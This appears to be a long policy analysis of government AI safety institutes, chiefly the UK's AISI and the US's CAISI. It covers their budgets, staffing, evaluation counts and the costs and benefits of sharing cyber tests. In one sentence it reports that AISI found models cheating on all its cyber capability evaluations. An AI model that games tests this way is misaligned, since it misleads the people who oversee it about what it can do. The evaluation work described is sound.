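The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit. UK AISI had written to him that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. This supports faster cooperation, but also caution about recognising any result as proof that a model is safe.

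On 4 December, King Charles hosted a reception in London to mark the publication of ten principles for AI. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, had developed them in confidential talks after the King's meeting with technology leaders in September. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

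Accounts of the companies' commitment differ. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft as signatories. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports only that people from these companies helped work on the text. Ditchley said the principles were not meant as a system of regulation. They may encourage developers to be more open with testers, but they do not appear to commit any government to accept another government's tests.

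UK AISI has promised to publish standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December, and these could matter more. To support mutual recognition, they would have to specify tests, scoring rules and records in enough detail for one institute to check another's work. General principles would change little.

British officials expect the diplomacy to have two stages, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). The first would produce technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. The second would be a formal international agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs both countries' support.

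Britain, Canada and Japan could start without the Americans by agreeing to accept one another's results on a few tests of open models, which all three can already access. If the results proved reliable, the three countries would have a working agreement to show the Americans before trying to extend it to unreleased models.

The timetable makes an early deal unlikely. Enikos reports that the organisers in Miami planned no separate session on technology, and that a former British G20 negotiator expected detailed talks only in 2027. Andrew Strait, who worked at UK AISI until August, thought fully developed standards would take years.

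## Staff, money and specialist skills across the institutes

If Britain, Canada and Japan agreed to accept one another's test results, the benefit to each would be limited by how much the other two could test. Britain would contribute more than most partners could, because its institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The American institute gets $10 million, although most of the leading developers are in the United States.

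### What the members have

UK AISI took on 23 researchers in the four months to February 2024, according to its third progress report, and had more than 100 technical staff by July 2026, according to its parent department, DSIT (2026). UK AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. It also has priority access to computing power in national research programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, but that sum is not part of the institute's budget.

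In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not specify how many years the money covers. Spread over two years, it would almost double the institute's annual budget, but over four it would increase the budget by a little less than half.

CAISI, the American institute, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. MeriTalk had earlier reported a one-off $10 million award from the fund to help CAISI grow. The loan explains why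 Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times.

| Member | Technical staff | Annual budget | Computing power | Access to unreleased models | Specialist fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over 100 (July 2026) | £66m (January 2026), before the £120m promised in October | Priority access to programmes worth over £1.5bn | Yes, if developers agree | Cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, influence on people |
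| United States | No exact figure found; UK AISI has over three times as many staff in all (July 2026) | $10m (fiscal 2026), without the loan | No figure found | Yes, if developers agree; some tests in classified settings (May 2026) | Cyber, chemistry and biology, security of AI agents, foreign models, measurement (December 2025) |
| Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Known only in part, from the joint exercises |

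The eight members marked "not researched" in the last row may well publish their figures. The British government claimed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that UK AISI had the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body. If so, none of the eight has a team as large, though some may have more testers than CAISI.

Budgets are only a rough guide to how much testing an institute can do. UK AISI also researches ways to make models safer and can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The administration's AI plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, including work on voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. But CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which national security experts from across the government give feedback on evaluations and sometimes take part in them. Their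 salaries presumably come from other agencies rather than out of the $10 million.

### Why counts of evaluations do not compare

CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. UK AISI had evaluated over 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. From these counts, CAISI might appear to do more work than UK AISI with an eighth of the money.

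UK AISI counts models, while CAISI counts evaluations, a term its announcement does not define. A model that goes through a cyber test, a biology test and a safeguards test adds one to UK AISI's total, but might add one or three to CAISI's. The British figure is a minimum. UK AISI published it in December 2025, and DSIT was still using it in July 2026.

The counts also don't reflect how hard each evaluation was. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. A classified test of an unreleased model takes far more preparation but may add no more to the counts.

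Suppose the Japanese institute runs an automated test on ten models, and two people spend three days on each. It has used 60 person-days and can report ten evaluations. The Canadian institute has five people examine a single model for six weeks, which takes 150 person-days, and it can report only one. (These figures are invented.)

Adding the national totals together would also probably count some models twice, because Britain and the United States both tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The institutes could publish more useful figures by listing the model version, the dangers tested for and the staff time spent on each review.

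Transformer compares the institutes differently, using the documents that developers publish with their models. The documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is some evidence that UK AISI, the larger institute, gets more done. But developers decide what to include, and the American government may keep some of CAISI's findings secret. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows that it can find serious flaws.

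### A few hundred evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. It puts METR at about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, at about 15 to 20. UK AISI's technical staff, about 100 people, bring the total for the three organisations to roughly 140 to 170. If "a few hundred" means 300, about a third of these people work for the British government.

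The estimate is approximate and leaves out the developers' own safety teams, which have far more computing power and staff than outside evaluators. It may also be too high, because some of UK AISI's technical staff work on solutions instead of tests. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo or other evaluators, so they know the field well but have an interest in seeing it grow.

Specialists in frontier models are concentrated in the United States and Britain. Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards, and all eight are in one of those two countries. An institute in Nairobi or Seoul therefore cannot easily make up for a small team by hiring local specialists.

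The shortage is worse in some fields than in others. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security auditing, such as testing a company's network for weaknesses, as mature and widely used. Institutes can recruit from that profession and teach the recruits about AI. People who can get the most out of an unfamiliar model or protect its weights from theft will be much harder to hire. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could soon cover the whole industry with fairly basic audits by drawing on neighbouring professions, but could not meet demand if every developer wanted the most rigorous kind.

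### Shared experts and suppliers

A joint review offers less of a second opinion if both institutes depend on the same outsiders, such as METR, which supplied many of UK AISI's software tasks in 2024. UK AISI and CAISI have both worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to protect confidential data. UK AISI and Anthropic tried its software on secure hardware, so that the evaluator and the developer could each keep their material private during a test. Brundage and colleagues note that the two organisations had used it only on small systems not in commercial use. CAISI began its own collaboration with OpenMined in March 2026 (Collins, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). This overlap is fairly harmless, because OpenMined supplies a tool and does not judge how dangerous a model is. But if both institutes came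 to depend on the software, a flaw in it could expose the secrets of both.

There may be many more shared contractors. Developers sometimes do not disclose who evaluated their models, and confidential contracts often prevent evaluators from describing their work, so outsiders cannot tell how many people have advised the British and US governments as well as the companies.

The two institutes have recruited senior staff from the same laboratories. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led work on aligning models at OpenAI. These staff know how developers train and test their systems, which is hard to learn from outside. They may also share their former employers' assumptions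 about which dangers matter most.

Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts also hold shares in frontier AI companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they examine and have everyone else disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, although they accept that a long wait could keep out people the field needs. In that case, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction.

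Secondments are another possible source of overlap. Britain's agreements with the United States, Australia and Canada all mention staff exchanges, but they don't show how many people have moved. A British tester who spends six months in Ottawa may teach the Canadians a great deal, but leaves London with one fewer tester during that time.

### Skills that only some members have

Sharing is most useful when one institute has expertise that another cannot easily acquire. Language is the most obvious example, since Canada's institute could judge answers in Farsi and Telugu, and Kenya's could judge them in Kiswahili. A rich institute could also hire speakers of these languages. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its job adverts that it may be able to hire people of any nationality, so it could recruit Kiswahili speakers in London.

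Knowledge of local fraud is harder to buy than translation. A translator in London can translate a phishing message into good Kiswahili without knowing which payment service Kenyans trust or how a criminal would imitate its staff. That knowledge also goes out of date as criminals change their methods, so other institutes would do better to ask Kenya for new tasks regularly than to reuse the ten it wrote in 2025.

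National security knowledge is the hardest to transfer. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and CAISI works closely with American intelligence agencies. Another member could not easily gain the same knowledge by hiring from abroad, because foreign recruits would normally need its security clearance, so it would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence services.

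### Skills and access that all of them lack

Other gaps affect every institute, so no member can fill them for another. Brundage and colleagues examined the work of outside evaluators in general, including governments, and found several:

- They knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, meaning whether its staff take risks seriously and can raise concerns.
- Evaluators had done little to establish whether a company's safeguards were strong enough to stop a clearly described attacker.
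- Most tests look for harm in a single use of a system and can miss harm that develops over months.
- Evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or access to a model's internal workings.
- They knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release.

The last two are mainly problems of access. UK AISI may have staff who could study a model's internal workings if a developer let them, and borrowing someone from Japan's institute would not get them that access. But all ten members could ask developers for better access together, which a company might find harder to refuse than a request from one member.

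The first three are at least partly problems of method. Agent testing has a similar problem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world, even for a job as simple as booking a flight. The members could split the cost of research into better methods, but until that research succeeds, ten institutes will know little more about these dangers than one would alone.

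### Pay, hiring and retention

Governments pay technical staff less than AI companies do. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that evaluation experts were especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say UK AISI also pays less than private employers, but think it has been good at attracting talent. Neither source gives the size of the gap. UK AISI's *Head of Business Operations* advert offers £67,250 to £79,440 a year, but the post is not technical, so it is a poor guide to engineers' pay.

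Britain has made up for some of this by hiring faster. Civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, but departments can make exceptions when they urgently need rare skills for a fixed period, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT's *Response* to questions about such appointments confirms that the institute was using them in 2024 for skills the civil service lacked. It later filled some of its most important posts this way. The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing, appointed for 24 months, and its head of alignment.

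Kratsios similarly thinks CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty". Short appointments suit experts who would not accept a government salary for long. But much of an evaluator's knowledge is practical, such as which prompts work or which failures are really faults in the test environment, and an institute can lose it when people leave. A foreign government that had checked the institute's competence would also need to check again after high staff turnover.

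CAISI's recent problems have more to do with politics than pay. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His replacement left after three months, and by November the centre still had no permanent director. A rule against hiring people from Anthropic would protect CAISI from one conflict of interest, but it would exclude some of the few people who know how that company builds its models.

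CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They may gain influence there, but the centre has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, so losing three experienced people would probably hurt its work if they stopped supervising tests. The best measure of whether either institute can keep its staff would be its turnover rate, which cannot be calculated from these cases.

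UK AISI has been more stable, though it too has an interim director, and the Civil Service has advertised the post (*Director AISI*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. It may also have to compete for staff with an AI Biosecurity Lab, which receives £100 million in the government's October package and will presumably want people who understand both AI and biology. CAISI is also looking for biosecurity experts and computational biologists. The package also funds a centre in Manchester to train government experts in cyber security and AI, which should eventually increase the supply of specialists.

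More money for CAISI could have a similar effect. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. With that much, CAISI could hire dozens of evaluators. Many would probably come from the developers, METR or other institutes, so the number of experienced evaluators outside the companies would rise by less than CAISI hired.

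## What dividing the work saves and what it loses

Hiring and training evaluators takes years, so for now the institutes' best chance of completing more reviews is to make better use of the people they have. If they divide the work, they avoid repeating it and can combine specialists from different countries, but they also lose some chances to notice a danger because fewer teams look for it. Three small models with invented figures illustrate how large these effects could be.

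### Effort

Britain, Canada and Japan each want to know how well six new models can break into company networks. Building the test takes 100 expert-weeks (weeks of work by one specialist). Running it on each model and interpreting the results takes another 20. An institute that does everything itself spends 100 + 6 × 20 = 220 expert-weeks, so the three together spend 660.

If Britain does the work for all three, the other two will still want to check it. They might read a sample of the transcripts, rerun a few tasks and ask about the settings. If each spends four expert-weeks per model on this, checking takes 48 expert-weeks and the total falls to 268.

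| Arrangement | Building | Running | Checking | Total expert-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three work alone | 300 | 360 | 0 | 660 |
| They share one test, and each runs it on every model | 100 | 360 | 0 | 460 |
| Britain builds and runs the test, and the others check | 100 | 120 | 48 | 268 |
| Britain works alone, and the others do nothing | 100 | 120 | 0 | 220 |

Building the test only once accounts for 200 of the 392 weeks saved. The institutes can therefore get about half the saving by sharing the test, without relying on one another's results.

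Canada and Japan save 196 weeks each, enough for each to build a test for some other danger and run it on four of the six models. The three countries would then learn about more dangers with the same staff.

But 660 weeks is the right comparison only if all three institutes would otherwise have done the work. If only Britain has the staff or the access, the alternative is 220 weeks of British work, and sharing raises the total to 268 without adding a review. The extra 48 weeks may still be worthwhile, because the checks can reveal mistakes and give two more governments a reason to trust the finding. The British institute also has to answer its partners' questions, and if that takes another 48 weeks, it could have tested two more models in that time.

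The more realistic comparison depends on the test. Several institutes could each write a set of multiple-choice questions, but a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, is much harder to build. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public hacking challenges to building its own ranges, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software.

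UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute had help from SpecterOps, an American security company, despite its own large staff. Few other members of the Network could have built such a range alone, so the comparison with 220 weeks is probably more accurate for tests like this.

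### What a partner can reuse

Sharing saves the most on things a second institute can easily reuse, such as software, tests and results, although tests and results go out of date. An hour of a specialist's time or of access to an unreleased model can't be reused this way.

| Input | What a second institute can reuse | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Nearly all of it | Staff to install it and a secure place to run it |
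| A test | The tasks and scoring rules, until models master them | Computing power and access for each new run |
| A result | The finding about that version of the model | Its own judgement of what the finding means at home |
| Expert hours | Notes and training materials | People with the skills |
| Access time | Nothing, unless the developer extends it | The developer's agreement |

UK AISI says its free tools now include, besides Inspect, dozens of ready-made evaluations and an "Engineering Playbook" with parts of its testing system. Another tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. A small institute could use it to review more transcripts in the same time, but someone who understands cyber attacks would still have to interpret them.

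Some of these tools can also help institutes use less of the resources they cannot share. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a program that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and keeps running it where uncertainty is still high. The institute built it because good evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive while developers' release schedules leave less time for them.

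Every institute that repeats a test pays for the computing again. Help Net Security reports that in the Zero Energy tests, a typical run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens and cost $168, while one by the earlier GPT-6 Astra cost $429. At those prices, the 23 completed runs by the two models would cost a little under $7,000. Simpler tests cost far less per run. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), 21,730 recent runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

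For a national institute, $7,000 is small compared with the salaries of the people who spent five months building the range. Another institute could easily afford to repeat the test if it had the range, a secure place to run it and access to the models.

Access may be the scarcest of these. Diario TI's Spanish-language article *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI also said that the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Britain had therefore regained early access to OpenAI's models by then, if only for a few days.

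Twelve runs of about 15 hours each add up to some 185 hours, but four days have only 96, so UK AISI must have carried out several runs at once. A second institute with its own access during those four days could have tested the model for something else, such as help with biological weapons. If it had arrived on the fifth day, it would have needed OpenAI to grant more time.

Results are easy to pass on but apply only to the version tested. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on its two ranges at the time. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems.

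Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A government that had accepted the April result as its record of "Mythos Preview" would soon have been wrong about what the model could do, even though the institute had made no mistake.

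### Scarce specialists

Expert-weeks are a misleading measure if a review needs several kinds of expert and one kind is in short supply. Suppose a review takes four cyber specialists and two biologists one month. Institute A has 12 cyber specialists and two biologists, and Institute B has four cyber specialists and six biologists.

Suppose a review takes four cyber specialists and two biologists a month. Institute A has 12 cyber specialists and two biologists, while institute B has four cyber specialists and six biologists. Each can complete only one review a month by itself, because A runs out of biologists and B runs out of cyber specialists. Together they have 16 cyber specialists and eight biologists, so by pooling their staff they can complete four reviews a month instead of two without hiring anyone.

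The gain disappears if B also has only two biologists:

| | Cyber specialists | Biologists | Reviews a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| B alone | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| A and B together | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Smaller B alone | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A and smaller B together | 16 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, the two institutes complete two reviews a month, the same number as they would have completed separately, and eight cyber specialists have nothing to do. Hiring more cyber specialists would not increase the number of reviews. Each additional pair of biologists would allow one more review a month, until all the cyber specialists were busy.

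The institutes could still report four reviews by assigning one biologist to each instead of two. A minister would see that output had doubled, but each review would have half the biological expertise. Review capacity counts only reviews of a stated quality, so it would not have increased. If pooling spreads the same few experts over more work, it will most likely happen this way, because the total looks better and outsiders rarely learn how many specialists worked on a report.

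The problem is worse if the two biologists at A are the same outside contractors as the two at the smaller B. The institutes' combined lists then show four biologists, but there are only two, who together can support one review a month. Institutes that plan to pool their staff should therefore compare names before counting how many people they have, though confidential contracts may make this difficult.

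*Safer together* argues that institutes that specialise would compete less for scarce talent. In the model, A could recruit only cyber specialists and B only biologists, so they would not bid against each other for the same people. But they would then depend on each other. If B left the partnership, A would still have just two biologists and could complete only one review a month, however many cyber specialists it had hired.

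Pooling would also not double the output if B's biologists lacked clearance to see A's biological tests, or if developers gave the two institutes access to only two models that month.

### What a second review catches

A second team may find what the first one missed. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that any single review has a 30 per cent chance of missing. If two reviews are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent.

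Independence here means that one team's failure makes the other's no more likely. Two institutes that use the same tests and think in the same way will tend to miss the same dangers. A correlation, ρ, measures this tendency, with 0 for independent reviews and 1 for reviews that always succeed or fail together. If each review misses the danger with probability p, the probability that both miss it is:

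P = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195. Out of 100 such dangers, one review would miss 30 on average, two independent reviews would miss nine, and two reviews with a correlation of 0.5 would miss 19 or 20. If the first of the two correlated teams misses a danger, the second has a 65 per cent chance of missing it too.

If the governments accept one review and drop the other, the risk goes back up to 30 per cent. That is an increase of 21 percentage points if the reviews were independent and 10.5 if their correlation was 0.5. Dropping the second review would not increase the risk if it made the same errors as the first.

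Sharing test settings is one way institutes can come to make the same errors. In 2026, UK AISI compared models on a fixed set of hacking tasks, limiting them to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different years would be comparable. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and also solved the sixth every time without it. Two institutes that adopted the same limit could both underestimate the model on that sixth task, and would probably take their agreement as confirmation. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast the frontier appears to move.

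A model that cheats on a shared test can also mislead every institute that runs the test in the same way. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A team with its own tests has a better chance of noticing something new. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, also tested GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's results on Zero Energy give the impression of a leap from nothing, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, to complete mastery. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more gradual picture of the same two models:

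| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Both evaluators found a large improvement, so the Zero Energy result is unlikely to be a quirk of one simulated network. Irregular's results also show that the older model already had some of the ability and that the newer one still had limits. GPT-6 Astra did better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its medium ones, which casts some doubt on the difficulty ratings.

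Irregular is not completely separate from UK AISI, however. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Irregular and another company, Crystal Peak Security, helped to build the institute's advanced hacking tasks. If the same specialists write tasks for both organisations, they may overlook the same kinds of attack in both sets. The correlation between two such evaluators is unknown, and 0.5 is only a mid-range guess.

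A second review can be useful even when it finds nothing new, because it gives the public more than the developer's word. OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. UK AISI's researchers considered their results consistent with that rating, according to News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

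A government has to weigh these benefits against what the second team could do instead. If another model is equally likely to be dangerous and would otherwise go unreviewed, sending the team there cuts the chance of missing its danger from 100 to 30 per cent, a gain of 70 percentage points. A second look at the first model gains at most 21 points, so it is the better choice only if the first model's danger would do more than about three times as much harm as the other's, or nearly seven times as much if the reviews have a correlation of 0.5.

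If every important model already has one review, a partner can either run the test again or check the first team's review, which takes less work. In the effort model, a check took four expert-weeks and a second test took 20. To protect as well as a second review with a correlation of 0.5, the check would have to catch 35 per cent of the dangers that the first team missed. That is plausible for mistakes in scoring, which a partner can find from the records, as the Network's members did with Singapore's mathematics score in 2024. A check is much less likely to reveal a danger that nobody tested for.

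The model also leaves out false alarms. If two independent reviews each have a one in ten chance of wrongly reporting a danger, governments that act when either review reports one will act wrongly 19 per cent of the time. Institutes with two reviews therefore need time to settle disagreements as well as to do the tests.

### Zero Energy and the life of a test

Under the effort model's assumptions, one test would serve for six models. UK AISI similarly hoped to reuse the Zero Energy range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would complete the range, and TRT Haber reports that the institute planned to use it for several months.

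Both Astra models mastered the range at once. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", A News reports. The institute may have more experience of testing frontier models than any other government body, yet it misjudged how long its own test would last, so other institutes should not expect to do better.

The same thing had happened to its earlier tests, though not as fast:

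| Test | How models caught up |
|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks | No model solved any before April 2025; Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts a year later |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview failed in April 2026, and a newer version completed it by May |
| Zero Energy | Both Astra models completed it the first time UK AISI tested them on it |

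In April, UK AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models, and it promised harder ones. Zero Energy had much better security than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in.

The miscalculation may be partly due to models improving while the ranges were being built. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2.1 in the five months it takes to build a range. A range that was just beyond the best models when work began would be within their reach by the time it was ready.

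The rate is uncertain. In November 2025 the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and the next two models it reported on did better than either estimate predicted. It also cautions that the curve describes past results and is not a forecast. But an institute that spends five months building a test and wants it to last a year after that probably has to make it far too hard for current models, and then has little evidence about whether the difficulty is right.

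Building tests together saves more when the tests are short-lived. If the three institutes in the effort model need a new test for every two AI models and work separately, each spends 300 expert-weeks building tests and 120 running them, for a combined total of 1,260. If Britain does the work and the others check it, the total is 468. That saves 792 expert-weeks, about twice the 392 saved with longer-lived tests.

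Britain itself is worse off, because six reviews now take it 420 weeks instead of 220. Unless its staff grows, it will complete fewer reviews, whether or not partners check them. Partners would help more by building every other test than by checking all of Britain's.

Advice about methods can also go out of date. In the Network's agent exercise of July 2025, a larger token budget hardly improved the results. By April 2026, UK AISI was allowing up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. An institute that had kept its token budget small because of the earlier finding would have badly underestimated the newer model.

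A test that the strongest models have mastered can still show whether a weaker model has caught up, though it can no longer show which of the strongest is best or how fast they are improving. The British and American review of Kimi K3 used a range called The Last Ones as its network attack test, three months after Mythos Preview first completed it. UK AISI has also used the range to measure how far open models are behind closed ones.

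Zero Energy would also be a good range for Britain to share. Frontier models have outgrown it, which makes it less useful to Britain, but it would be just as useful to an institute that mainly tests open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with abilities comparable to the Astra models during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Australia, Canada or Japan could test those models without asking a developer for access. UK AISI also plans to test other companies' models on the range, The Jakarta Post reports.

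A partner should wait for the repaired version of the range, though. Diario TI reports that UK AISI's review missed the configuration error that gave the models a head start. If three institutes had used the range, all three would have had the same flaw in their results. According to Mathur, the next version will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It should show more clearly which part of the attack a model can carry out, but its scores will not be directly comparable with those from the original.

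### Leaks into training

A test can also lose its value without anyone noticing, if its tasks and solutions get into training data and a model scores well from memory. Developers may include them by accident when they collect text from the internet. A partner institute might expose them by publishing a transcript too early or storing the tasks on a poorly protected server.

A test is more likely to leak when more institutes hold it, but sharing tests does not necessarily increase the expected work of replacing them. For example, if each institute has a 5 per cent chance of leaking its test in a given year and a replacement takes 100 expert-weeks, three institutes with separate tests can expect to spend a total of 15 expert-weeks a year on replacements. If all three share one test, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, so they can expect to spend about 14 expert-weeks.

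With separate tests, the chance that all three leak in the same year is one in 8,000, so at least one institute will almost always have a sound test. With a shared test, a leak by one careless partner leaves all three without a sound test. If no one notices the leak, all three institutes will report the same inflated score, and each will think the others have confirmed it.

The institutes can limit this danger if each keeps some tasks private. They would share most of the test and compare a model's scores on the shared and private tasks. A much higher score on the shared tasks would be reason to suspect a leak. UK AISI similarly compared scores on public and private tasks when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Building the private tasks takes extra work, so some of the saving is lost.

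A test can leak even if an institute never shares it with a partner. When an institute tests a model on a developer's servers, it sends its tasks there and has to trust the developer to keep them out of the next model's training data. That exposure grows with each institute that uses the test and each developer whose models are tested.

### Waiting for a partner

Two institutes have to agree on a plan, security arrangements and what each may disclose. If they start negotiating only when a developer offers access, they can lose much of their testing time. Two weeks of negotiation would use up a third of a six-week access period. UK AISI had only days with GPT-6.2 Astra and could not have spent any of them negotiating with Canada.

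Delay also shortens the useful life of a test. Zero Energy took five months to build. At the doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks that models could complete became about twice as long in that period. If UK AISI had added three months of negotiation, they would have become more than three times as long before the test was first used.

Partners can work quickly when they already have most of what they need. UK AISI and CAISI reviewed Kimi K3 in one week without building a new test. They used The Last Ones, which UK AISI already had, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they also used a public benchmark and CAISI's existing comparison of American and Chinese models since early 2025. Access was also simpler because Moonshot had already released the model.

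Before any developer offers access to an unreleased model, the institutes could agree on most of the terms, including who builds which test, which settings to record and what each may tell the other. The institute that gets access first could then start at once and send the developer any urgent warning without waiting for its partner's check. That check might come too late to influence the release, but it could still lead the developer to correct a fault or the first institute to correct its report.
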